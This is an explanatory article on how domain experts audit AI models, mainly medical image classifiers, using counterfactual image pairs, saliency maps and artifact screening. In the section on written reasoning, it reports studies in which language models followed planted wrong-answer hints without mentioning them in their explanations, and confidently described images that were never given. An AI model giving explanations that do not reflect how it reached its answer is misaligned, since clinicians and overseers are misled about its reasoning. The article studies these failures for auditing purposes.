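# Human expert review as a method for auditing AI model reasoning

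## What an expert audit examines and why accuracy is not enough

An expert audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a structured review in which domain experts, such as dermatologists, physicians or mathematicians, judge test cases chosen or altered to show what the model's decisions depend on. A dermatologist might compare two versions of a photograph that a skin-cancer classifier labels differently and write down every difference between them. A physician might read the steps a chatbot wrote on its way to a diagnosis and mark the unsound ones. Accuracy tests are not enough because they measure only how often a model is right, and a model can be right very often for reasons unrelated to the task.

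Classifiers for COVID-19 are a well-documented case. In 2020, several research groups published neural networks (programs that learn statistical patterns from examples) that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington trained networks in the same way and then investigated them. Their study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 and forms a chapter of DeGrave's dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024). Their main network reached an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources as the training data, but 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

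The problem was that the positive and negative images came from different sources. The roughly 400 positive images came from figures in publications and from websites, while the 112,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. For example, the small markers that radiographers place on X-rays to show left or right differed in style. When the investigators swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated odds that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches produced a smaller change.

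A test at a new hospital is not enough, because it catches only the clues that stop working there. In both of the study's data sets, men made up a larger share of the positive cases, and networks of the same design could accurately predict a patient's sex from an X-ray. A network could therefore use sex as a clue without losing accuracy at the new hospital. The patient's position in the frame was also correlated with the diagnosis in both sets. DeGrave concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. Cropping every image to its centre removed the markers but did not help, probably because plenty of other clues remained.

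### Hidden processes and written reasoning

Model reasoning is the process that leads from a model's input to its output, whether or not the model writes any of it down. People could once look this process up in a specification. The M1000 ImageChecker, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved for breast screening in 1998, detected two patterns that its developers had specified: clusters of at least three bright spots, and lines radiating from a common point. A neural network has no such specification. It passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic and returns a number, and the units in between, perhaps millions of them, are mostly hard to describe in medical terms. An expert who wants to know how an image classifier works therefore has to infer the process from its behaviour, by changing the image, observing the number and describing the change in words.

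Language models have a hidden process too, but they also produce written reasoning, the step-by-step text that comes before or with an answer. This text is in the expert's own language and often reads well, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details, including medical findings, more than 60% of the time. Someone who read only the output could not tell that there had been no image.

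Researchers distinguish two easily confused properties of an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person, and faithfulness, which is how well it matches what produced the output. A fluent description of an absent X-ray is plausible but unfaithful. A note that the classifier responded to the letter in the corner would be faithful, but no radiologist would find it a convincing reason for a diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

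Two studies tested whether models' explanations of their medical answers reflect how they reached them. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to three commercial models, since superseded, that answered 86–92% of them correctly. When a hint naming a wrong option as the answer was added, the models chose that option 74–85% of the time. Two of the three almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third mentioned it in about half the cases. The researchers also blanked out, one at a time, the parts of the question that a model's stated steps relied on, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and found that removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer in 23.3%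 of cases.

The hint result is the stronger evidence, because a question may contain several clues that are each sufficient alone, and removing any one of them then changes nothing even if the model used them all. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less behind correct answers (21%) than behind incorrect ones (40%), and read this as a sign of superficial pattern-matching. Redundant clues could also explain it, since easy questions tend to have more clues than they need. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly.

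### Shortcuts, attributes, artifacts and pairs

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. The X-ray markers were one. DeGrave describes classifiers for a collapsed lung that relied on another, the presence of a chest drain. Physicians insert the drain after they have found the collapse, so a classifier that depends on it finds the patients who least need to be detected. Recognizing this problem takes some medical knowledge, which is a good part of the reason to include experts in the audit.

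An attribute is any feature that an expert can name and that differs between two versions of a case, such as darker pigment in a mole or visible hair beside it. An attribute may or may not be relevant to the diagnosis. Dark pigment is a good reason to suspect melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, but hair probably is not. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Stanford dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a model might rely on hair because its training set happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin.

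Most of the worked detail on image classifiers comes from *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), an audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, with Daneshjou as a senior author. They examined five skin-cancer classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, with the help of two dermatologists. Their test cases were counterfactual pairs, each consisting of two versions of one case, altered so that the model's output differs or so that only one chosen detail differs. The real image from which a pair is made is the reference image. In one example, the reference image was a photograph of a mole, and an image generator made two versions that differed in the mole's pigment and in spots on the surrounding skin. One of the apps scored the first version at 0.08 for malignancy, far below its threshold of 0.50, and the second above the threshold. The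 X-ray with a swapped marker is the other type of pair, in which the investigator chooses the detail in advance.

Generators also introduce flaws, called artifacts, into the test cases they make, such as a blotch that looks like a water droplet on the skin. An expert could mistake an artifact for evidence about the model. A ruler photographed beside a mole is not an artifact, because it belongs to the original case, and a classifier may well use it as a shortcut.

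### What saliency maps leave out

Most investigators of image classifiers start with a saliency map, a copy of the image with colour over the regions that most affect the output. Gradient-based methods measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Removal-based methods blank out or blur parts of the image and record the effect. The popular Grad-CAM method weights the activity of units in a late layer of the network by their influence on the output, using the fact that these units still correspond roughly to places in the image.

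These maps helped in the COVID-19 study, where they highlighted the left–right markers that the investigators could then swap. But a marker sits by itself in a corner, while most features that interest a dermatologist are not isolated in this way. DeGrave and colleagues tried three methods on their skin-cancer classifiers: Expected Gradients, which is gradient-based; Kernel SHAP, which is removal-based and took about an hour of computing per image; and Grad-CAM. The maps showed only that the classifier might focus on the lesion, and even this varied with the method. Counterfactual versions of the same photographs pointed to redness, darker pigment, a greater number of colours and a blue-white veil over the lesion. All of these occupy the same patch of skin, so colouring the patch cannot separate them. Nor can a map pick out a pink tint that covers the whole photograph. The published comparison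 covers three lesions and one classifier and relies on the investigators' own reading of the maps, so it illustrates the problem rather than measuring it, but the problem comes from where the features lie and would remain with more lesions.

A saliency map shows which part of an image influences a model, but not what the model uses there. Even the location is less reliable than it looks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the animal. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The first group of networks learned the shortcut, since their AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the animal. Yet five methods of computing saliency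 highlighted the watermark in test pictures for all three groups. Whether the picture contained a watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in how much the maps emphasised that area, and whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, gave similar pictures.

A saliency map that highlights a sensible area does not guarantee a correct decision either. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two X-ray classifiers at their training hospital and at hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. On 520 findings, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark a single point. At the Vietnamese hospitals,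 57% of one classifier's positive calls were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut this to 42%, while keeping the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest cut it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting by map did slightly worse than keeping every call.

Findings conflict to some extent on how serious the fault is. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the network's weights, which would mean the maps reflect the image and not the model. Chapagai and colleagues ran that check on their own Grad-CAM maps, which did change. It seems a map can depend on what a network has learned and still be a poor guide to it.

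### How an audit differs from a benchmark and from clinical use

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. They took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image-capable model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this by exploiting patterns in the wording of the questions. The larger models, tested on six other benchmarks, kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing.

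Many of those questions may not have needed the image, but for *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had clinicians pick out 175 that did. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66% of these right with the image and 38% without it, where guessing would give 20%. The image therefore contributed to the score, and so did something else. The score with the image combines both effects, and only a test that changes the input can separate them.

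A physician who consults an AI system about a patient also judges its output, sometimes alongside a saliency map or written explanation. But the physician wants the right decision for that one patient, and may overrule the system without learning why it erred. An auditor wants to draw a general conclusion about the model, which requires many cases, including some that no clinic would produce. In the skin-cancer audit, for example, a generator made both images in every pair, and the dermatologists did not have to make a correct diagnosis. Relying on physicians to detect faults while treating patients also looks risky. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

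### The stages of an audit

An expert audit has six stages. DeGrave and colleagues went through all of them.

1. Make the cases. The investigators trained ten image generators, one for each classifier on each of two types of photograph, to turn a reference image into a more benign and a more malignant version. With a language model, auditors can rewrite a detail of the question instead.
2. Screen them. The investigators dropped pairs that did not push the classifier's output to opposite sides of its threshold, and either dermatologist could reject an image for visible artifacts.
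3. Blind and randomise. Blinding means withholding facts that could sway a reviewer, such as which model a case came from or what it predicted. The investigators shuffled the pairs from all five classifiers together and varied which version appeared on the left.
4. Annotate. Working separately, each dermatologist chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded every attribute that differed and which version had more of it.
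5. Add up. For each classifier the investigators counted how often the dermatologists had noted each attribute, and in which direction. One pair says little about a classifier; they had thousands of responses. How far the experts agree with each other affects what such a count is worth.
6. Test the claim on the model. The dermatologists had often noted a pinker background in one version of a pair, so the investigators shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs by computer and checked that each classifier's output moved as the notes implied. Colour was the convenient case. No available software could reliably add or remove most of the other attributes without disturbing the rest of the image, so for those the claim still rested on the pairs.

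## Making counterfactual images for experts to compare

Investigators who already suspect a feature can edit it in or out by hand, as with the markers on the chest X-rays. Otherwise, they need a program to find changes that affect the model's output. For their skin-cancer audit, published in its final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, which forces the generator to make them more realistic.

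An ordinary GAN could learn to turn photographs of harmless moles into images that resemble melanomas, but the changes would show how the two sets of photographs differ, not how a classifier tells them apart. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out that such images explain a classifier only if it is always right. Real classifiers make mistakes and may ignore some of the features that separate the two groups. The researchers worked with a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, and they trained their generator partly on whether that classifier assigned the generated images to the intended class.

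### Training a generator against a classifier

DeGrave and colleagues did the same with a variant of Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, a method that Singla, Pollack and colleagues published in 2020. The generator receives a photograph and a whole number from 0 to 9, which represents the score that the classifier should give the new image. The investigators divided the classifier's range of scores, 0 to 1, into ten equal bins, so 0 means a score below 0.1 and 9 means a score of at least 0.9. The target is the middle of the bin, so a 7 should produce a version of the photograph that scores about 0.75. Stepping through the bins in order gives a series of images in which the features that matter to the classifier gradually become more pronounced, hence the method's name.

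During training, the program picks photographs and target bins at random, and adjusts the generator to reduce a single number, the loss:

L = λGAN·LGAN + λrec·Lrec + λf·Lf

The three λs are weights, which the investigators set to 1, 3 and 1. The other symbols stand for three requirements for the new image.

- LGAN is the demand for realism. The discriminator gives each image a number, which is high if the image resembles a real photograph. LGAN is the average of these numbers for generated images with the sign reversed, so it falls as the images become more convincing.
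- Lrec is the demand for similarity, or reconstruction. It adds up two pixel-by-pixel differences: |x − G(x, b)| + |x − G(G(x, c), b)|. Here x is the photograph, G the generator, b the bin of the photograph's present score and c the target bin. In the first part, the generator gets the photograph with its present bin and should return it unchanged. In the second, it alters the photograph to reach the target, then gets its own altered version with the old bin and should restore the original. A generator that swapped the mole for a different one would find it hard to get back.
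- Lf is the demand that the classifier change its output. It measures the gap between the target and the actual score with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. For a target of 0.95, it is 0 if the image scores 0.95, about 0.5 if it scores 0.50, and about 2.65 if it scores 0.05.

To reduce Lf, the training program must calculate how each pixel of the new image affects the classifier's score, working backwards through the classifier's layers. The auditor therefore needs the classifier itself, not just its answers. Developers of several other skin-cancer systems refused to share theirs. The investigators audited close copies of two classifiers. For Scanoma, one of the two smartphone apps, they unpacked the installation file and rebuilt the network in their own software. On 1,000 test images, the copy's scores correlated with the original's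 at 0.99. ModelDerm began with a contrast adjustment that blocked the backward calculation, so they replaced the adjustment with a smooth approximation, and the correlation was 0.96.

DeGrave and colleagues' most important change to the original method was to stop giving the discriminator the target. *DISSECT* (2021) explains that the original discriminator receives the target and compares the generated images with real photographs that the classifier scored at about that level. Suppose that high-scoring photographs often contain a ruler. The generator can then pass the discriminator by drawing rulers, even if the classifier ignores them, and an expert would wrongly report that rulers matter. Without the target, the discriminator compares generated images with real photographs of every kind. DeGrave and colleagues checked the difference with an artificial red dot. An irrelevant change no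 longer helps the generator pass the discriminator, and it adds to Lrec because the generator has to undo it. They conclude that every attribute that differs within a pair is important to the classifier. This slightly overstates the result, since the loss penalizes irrelevant changes but does not rule them out.

### How far an image may depart from the original

Singla and colleagues suggested a reconstruction weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues found that at this weight, the most benign and most malignant versions of a photograph looked too similar for them to see what had changed. They lowered the weight step by step, inspecting randomly chosen photographs for ModelDerm, and settled on 3, where the differences were visible and both versions still resembled the original.

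If the weight is too high, the expert sees no difference to describe, though the score may still change because tiny adjustments to many pixels can alter a neural network's output without being visible to a person. If the weight is too low, the new image need not resemble the original. The generator can meet the other two demands by drawing any plausible melanoma, and the pair then differs in many ways unrelated to the classifier. The investigators chose the value 3 by eye, using one classifier, and a different value would probably have given the dermatologists longer or shorter lists of differences. They used the same value for all ten generators, which makes the five classifiers easier to compare. When they retrained a generator from scratch, the same attributes varied between the benign and malignant versions, so the results do not seem to depend on a single training run.

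The generator's design also affects what experts can find. The original generator lost fine hairs and drew stray lines, so the investigators switched to a design similar to CycleGAN, a network for translating between two sets of images. The new design kept the hairs, but CycleGAN handles large changes of shape poorly, and DeGrave warns that the generators may have been unlikely to change the size of a mole as a result. If the dermatologists seldom mentioned size, that is only weak evidence that the classifiers didn't use it.

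### Why both images in a pair are generated

In the example of the mole with spots on the surrounding skin, Scanoma scored the original photograph at 0.82, the benign version at 0.08 and the malignant version at 0.94. The dermatologists compared the two generated versions with each other. The original photograph and the benign version also fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but a generator tends to introduce its own changes into every image it makes. If it makes hair slightly fainter, a dermatologist who compares its output with a real photograph will note less hair, and the audit will wrongly count hair as something the classifier uses. When both images come from the generator, the hair is fainter in both, so the difference disappears.

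A second advantage is that the pair covers a wide range of scores, whatever the original image's score. In this example, comparing the reference image with its malignant version would show only what raises the score from 0.82 to 0.94, which would not change the diagnosis.

This protects only against flaws that the two versions share. If the generator adds a blotch only when producing a high-scoring image, the blotch will look like a sign of malignancy, so someone has to catch it in screening.

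### Changing one attribute at a time

The generator may change several attributes in the same pair. A dermatologist can record that the malignant version has a darker mole, more colours and less hair, but cannot tell from the pair how much each attribute contributed to the change in score, or whether two of them matter only in combination. *DISSECT* adds that the original method finds only one way to change the output. If darker pigment alone and redness alone would each change the score, the expert may see only one of them.

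A single visible change can have several possible explanations. In some malignant versions, the skin all around the mole was darker, which could reflect a darker complexion, dimmer light or a different camera setting. A classifier that responds to complexion treats darker skin itself as a sign of cancer. Because manufacturers often tune cameras for light skin, one that responds to lighting could still be unfair, though less directly. DeGrave tried to separate complexion from lighting by digitally changing the brightness of photographs, but the conclusions varied considerably with the method.

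StylEx makes counterfactual images by changing one visual property at a time. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied it at Google to eight classification tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the eye and retina. StylEx uses a type of GAN whose generator draws an image from a long list of numbers, which are coordinates in the "style space". Each coordinate tends to control one visual property. An added network, the encoder, converts a patient's image into these coordinates, and the generator redraws the image from them. The training loss penalises a redrawn image if the classifier scores it differently from the original. Without this penalty, the generator might produce a realistic image that lacks the subtle sign the classifier depends on.

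The search for attributes then goes as follows.

1. Take one image, and raise and lower one coordinate by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, leaving the others alone.
2. Redraw the image each time and record how much the classifier's prediction changes.
3. Do this for every coordinate and for many images.
4. For each coordinate, count the share of images in which the prediction moved by more than 0.15, and keep the coordinates with the largest shares.
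5. Drop any coordinate that moves predictions in opposite directions. Lang and colleagues did this to exclude changes that made the images unlike anything in the data.

The experts see the same image with one coordinate turned up or down, so any change in the prediction is due to that coordinate, and the size of the change is known. Changing one coordinate at a time also prevents a conspicuous change from hiding a faint one. For a classifier that detected low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye, the search found one coordinate for fainter blood vessels and another for thicker eyeliner. If both had changed at once, the experts might have noticed only the eyeliner.

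The search can miss features that matter. Five coordinates that each move the prediction by 0.10 would all fall below the cut-off, though together they might reverse the diagnosis. The last step could also discard a feature that counts for a disease in some patients and against it in others. The coordinates that the search does find need not match any established medical concept, and in some cases the experts could see the change but could not describe or explain it.

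StylEx also needs a lot of data and works best on images with a standard layout. Lang and colleagues say it struggles with images such as ordinary photographs of skin, which vary in background, distance and lighting. DeGrave and colleagues trained five of their generators on 889 such photographs. For a small set of varied images, the method that changes many attributes at once may be the only practical one of the two.

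### Diffusion models

Many newer image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used a diffusion model to make counterfactual photographs of the retina for a classifier that detects eye damage from diabetes. They added noise to a patient's photograph, stopping while some of its structure remained, and then removed the noise step by step. At each step, the diffusion model moved the image towards a realistic retina, the classifier moved it towards the chosen diagnosis, and a distance penalty limited how far it strayed from the original photograph.

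These are the same three requirements as in progressive exaggeration, but here they apply when each image is made rather than when the generator is trained. The diffusion model is trained without any classifier, so in principle one diffusion model could be used to audit many classifiers, whereas the skin-cancer audit needed a new generator for each one. But each image takes longer to make, about 1.14 minutes in this study.

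When the changes had to be small, images made with an ordinary classifier could look almost the same as the originals. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Such a classifier is less accurate, but the changes it suggests are easier to see. They combined the two by following the second classifier's direction only as far as it stayed within a certain angle of the first's. This makes sense for their aim of teaching clinicians and patients. In an audit, however, an expert could not be sure whether a change in the image reflected the classifier under examination or the second one.

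In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing one attribute at a time. Their diffusion model has seven controls, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for moles, such as irregular pigmentation or a blue-white veil. The team moves one control from 0 to 1, keeps the other six and the starting noise fixed, and records how the classifier's score changes. The classifier isn't used to make the images, so the same set can test any number of classifiers.

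At first, about four-fifths of one set of test images had an average colour outside the normal range for real photographs. This happened because the average colour of the starting noise largely determined that of the finished image. Correcting the noise reduced the share to 7–13%.

The controls were harder to fix. The team measured what each one changed using a separate network it had trained on experts' labels. Only four of the seven controls raised their own feature more than any other control raised it. One of those four, the pigmentation control, raised the reading for blue-white veil by 7.2 standard deviations and that for pigmentation by only 3.2. A follow-up analysis of six melanoma classifiers suggested that the veil accounted for little of their response to this control, but that a shift in overall colour mattered about as much as pigmentation. Most of the variation in the scores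 remained unexplained. A control named after one medical feature can evidently change several things at once, and colour and pigment are almost as hard to separate here as in the skin-cancer audit.

The approach still detects real dependencies. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to recognise one known feature each, using training images matched on the other six, and the controls identified the right feature every time. They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which left nothing about melanoma to learn. Eleven of these responded more to the pigmentation control than to the other main controls. The response was only about a quarter as strong as that of the real melanoma classifiers, but it means that a ranking of attributes is not enough without a comparison against classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

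No dermatologist examined the images, and the seven features were fixed in advance. Controls like these can measure the effect of a feature someone has already thought of, but they would not have revealed the eyeliner.

### Swapping parts between patients

Pairs can also come from real images alone, as in *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which uses magnetic resonance scans of the heart. Software outlines three structures: the cavity of the left ventricle, its muscular wall, and the cavity of the right ventricle. An expert chooses a scan, one or more of the structures, and scans from other patients for whom the classifier made the opposite prediction. The program replaces the chosen structures with those of the other patients, and the classifier scores the result. High blood pressure thickens the wall of the left ventricle, so a cardiologist can check whether a thinner wall makes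 a classifier less likely to predict high blood pressure.

The expert chooses which structure in the scan to swap and leaves the rest unchanged. If the prediction changes, the swapped structure must be responsible, but the expert can't tell whether its size, shape or texture mattered because all three changed together. Saliency maps have the same limitation, and neither method helps when the model relies on a tint that covers the whole image.

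The two medical experts who tried MiMICRI found it useful for comparing the influence of different structures, but they doubted that all the combined hearts were plausible. The parts of a heart depend on each other, so one patient's ventricle may not fit another patient's circulation. If it doesn't, the classifier might be responding to the mismatch.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) questions whether plausibility should matter so much. Its method uses no generator and builds the altered image from evidence about what drives the classifier's decision. The paper argues that the most informative image for an audit is one that stays close to the original and that the classifier gives the other diagnosis, even if another image would look more realistic. This argument has some merit, because a generator that draws only realistic skin cannot reveal how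 a classifier reacts to unrealistic patterns. But DeGrave required realism so that physicians could interpret the differences, and that is probably the better reason when people do the reviewing, since a dermatologist can name a blue-white veil but not a patch of pixels that resembles nothing on human skin.

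## Screening out artifacts

A dermatologist who compares two generated photographs will list every difference she can see, but some of those differences may have nothing to do with the classifier being audited. The image generator may have damaged the picture, or it may have made a convincing change that the classifier ignores. She can find visible damage by looking carefully, but detecting a change that the classifier ignores takes an experiment. Audits of language models use questions instead of pictures, and the questions can be faulty. For instance, a translation error can change the right answer to an arithmetic problem, so that a correct reply counts as a mistake. Detecting a faulty question takes a person who rereads it together with the model's full reply.

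### Visible damage

DeGrave and colleagues screened their skin-cancer pairs twice before the main review. The first screen was automatic and kept only pairs whose two versions the classifier scored on opposite sides of its decision threshold. The investigators had asked for scores of about 0.05 and 0.95, but a generator doesn't always produce the scores requested. Without this check, the dermatologists would have spent time on differences that did not change the diagnosis.

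In the second screen, two dermatologists separately checked every remaining image for artifacts, and either one could exclude an image. This strict rule makes sense when there are plenty of pairs, because discarding a good one does little harm, while keeping a damaged one can add a false attribute to the results. If each dermatologist independently missed 30% of the damaged images, both would miss only 9%. In practice, they probably tend to miss the same images, so the share missed by both would be higher.

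In the main review, the dermatologists could mark a pair as impossible to assess because of artifacts. The investigators dropped 4% of the images for this reason, although two dermatologists had already approved them. Perhaps a flaw that seems minor in a single image becomes a problem only when someone has to compare that image closely with another.

Even after this, DeGrave's list of recorded attributes includes "prominence of artifacts" and "blurriness". Blurriness was among the ten most frequent differences for Smart Skin Cancer Detection, one of the two phone apps, on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for the skin). The generator may have blurred the images, or the app may respond to blur, which is common in real photographs. Blurring real photographs by computer and recording the app's scores would separate the two explanations.

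### How well experts spot generated images

A visual screen depends on visible flaws, and better generators leave fewer of them. Ilanchezian and colleagues measured this with their photographs of the retina. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, each answered 80 questions. Each question showed two real photographs and one generated photograph for up to 20 seconds, and the participant had to pick the generated one. All three belonged to the same class, either healthy or damaged by diabetes, so the diagnosis gave no clue. The generated photograph came from the team's diffusion model in half the questions and from an older method in the rest. The older method adjusts pixels in whatever direction changes a classifier's output, with no generator to keep the result realistic.

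Participants picked out the diffusion images 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7–41.1%), which is little better, if at all, than the 33% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the older method's images, and the AI researchers spotted 80.6%. The older method left wave patterns around the signs of disease it added and stray lines where it removed them.

The same approach worked less well on cross-sectional scans of the retina. Ophthalmologists beat chance for all four diagnoses, and they found 66.7% of the scans that the model had changed from diseased to healthy. The model had filled in cavities with the right texture but had not restored the thickness of the layers. The AI researchers did significantly worse on these scans. This is a good reason to have domain experts do the screening, since anyone can see a stray line, but seeing that a smooth, plausible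 layer has the wrong thickness takes some knowledge of anatomy.

Practice seems to matter too. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* (2022), nine cardiologists who had never heard of GANs tried to identify generated images of blood flow in the heart. On average they did not do significantly better than guessing, but their accuracy rose by about 20% on a second attempt. Participants in the retinal study said they soon learned to recognise overly regular shapes. Screeners without some training on flawed examples will probably be most lenient with the images they see first.

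*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026) found that radiologists recognised few synthetic X-rays when they viewed them in isolation, and concluded that visual inspection alone is unlikely to be an adequate safeguard. That study is concerned with fraud, where every undetected fake is a failure. An audit is less demanding because the reviewers already know that the images are generated, and they will not list flaws they cannot see. But an invisible flaw may still have changed the classifier's output, and the dermatologists would then attribute the change to something visible.

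### Changes the classifier ignores

If a ruler in an image is well drawn, a reviewer can't tell by looking that the classifier ignores it. DeGrave and colleagues had therefore changed the original method to withhold the target score from the discriminator. They tested the change on a case where they could be fairly sure of the right answer.

1. They trained a classifier to tell melanomas from harmless look-alikes. None of its training images had a red dot in the corner, so it had no reason to learn to use one.
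2. They added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image, and to no others, in the set for training the generators.
3. They trained one generator with a discriminator that received the target and another with a discriminator that did not.
4. They compared the most benign and most malignant versions that each generator made of the same photographs.

The generator trained with the first discriminator altered the dot, while the other generator left it unchanged. An auditor who saw the first generator's pairs would have concluded that the classifier relied on red dots.

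This is convincing evidence that the original design can mislead, but weaker evidence that the new one is safe. The published result is a set of example images, not a count over many photographs. It is also easy for a generator to leave a dot in the corner unchanged, but it may be hard to darken a mole without changing the skin around it. Finally, the investigators inferred from the training data that the classifier ignored the dot, but a network can respond to features that were absent from its training data.

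The test also detects only false alarms, so a generator that never changed the corners of an image would pass it. The complementary test is to train a classifier that does rely on the dot and check that the generator alters the dot. Rahman and colleagues similarly trained classifiers to recognise one known feature each when testing their diffusion model.

Training the generator several times helps rule out artifacts that appear in only one run. For Scanoma, three separately trained generators changed the same attributes. Retraining does not catch artifacts caused by a design flaw, because if training rewards drawing red dots, the generator will learn to draw them in every run. The check is also slow, since each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

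*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues against using a generator because a generated image explains one black box with another. Its method starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased. It then identifies a small set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough on its own for that diagnosis. Finally, it gradually shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy image towards the values of that set until the classifier's output changes. If this fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

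The procedure gives the same result every time and uses no learned generator that could add a ruler. But the rectangle may leave hard edges, and the classifier could be responding to those artifacts. An optional final step smooths the edges, but the published algorithm does this after its last query to the classifier, so the finished image would need the threshold check again.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

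Automatic scoring of a language model can produce a false lead without any generator. Li (2026), in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, sets out a procedure for catching such cases. It begins with a set of 12 hand-written problems, later 18, such as arithmetic with a tempting wrong shortcut. A program varies the presentation of each problem by combining three settings:

- the form of the answer (direct, with a brief explanation, or after checking a tempting shortcut)
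- the distraction (none, an irrelevant number, or a sentence suggesting a shortcut)
- the instruction about the order in which to read the problem (normal, reversed or interleaved)

With three options for each setting, this gives 27 versions of a problem, none of which should change the right answer. The program extracts the final answer from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. A mismatch does not yet count as an error. It only sends the item to a reviewer, who answers three questions:

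1. Does the altered prompt still pose the same task, with the same facts, relations and correct answer?
2. Is the extracted answer really the model's final answer?
3. Is that answer wrong, and not just another way of writing the right one?

The item counts as a confirmed model error only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Disputed and unreviewed items do not count. Li tried the procedure on three small open-weight models.

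| Round | Replies | Automatic mismatches | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 problems, three models | 270 | 33 | 32 |
| 18 problems, one model | 90 | 6 | 5 |
| 18 problems, same model, longer run | 192 | 26 | 24 |

Review removed 4 of the 65 mismatches. All four resulted from how the answer was extracted or formatted, and none from a prompt that had changed the task. The rate is low, but the prompts were altered with short hand-written templates, which are about the safest kind of alteration. Free rewriting by a language model would probably go wrong more often. Repetition inflated the counts more than scoring faults did. The 24 confirmed errors in the last round came from only 12 distinct prompts, because the program drew some more than once. Li treats the distinct prompts as the discoveries.

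Li also compared selecting settings at random with an adaptive program that increasingly chose settings that had already produced mismatches. The adaptive program found 30 confirmed errors and random selection found 31. Adaptive search especially needs review because it responds to scoring faults and model mistakes in the same way. If the extraction program often misreads one answer format, the search will choose that format more and more.

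The procedure's main weakness is that the reviewer sees only the mismatches. A reply that matches the key goes unreviewed even if the model reached it by bad reasoning, as Li acknowledges. The same happens if the key is wrong and the model makes the same mistake. Li's files include a derivation of each answer, but no independent check of the whole set. Review can therefore lower the number of errors but never raise it. For an audit of reasoning, it would make sense to also send the reviewer a sample of the matching replies.

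### What screening removes

Screening also changes the sample. DeGrave and colleagues kept a photograph only if its pairs passed both screens for all five classifiers, which makes the comparison between classifiers fair. Without this rule, one classifier's pairs might come mostly from hairy skin and another's might not. The dermatologists would then mention hair more often for the first, whatever the classifiers relied on.

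The rule excludes many photographs, however. If 70% of photographs pass for each classifier and the failures are independent, 0.7⁵, or about 17%, pass for all five. The loss is smaller if the same photographs tend to fail each time. In the audit, 92 ordinary clinical photographs passed, and the investigators used 100 dermatoscope images to get a similar number. The clinical collection held 889 photographs, so about one in ten passed if the investigators screened them all.

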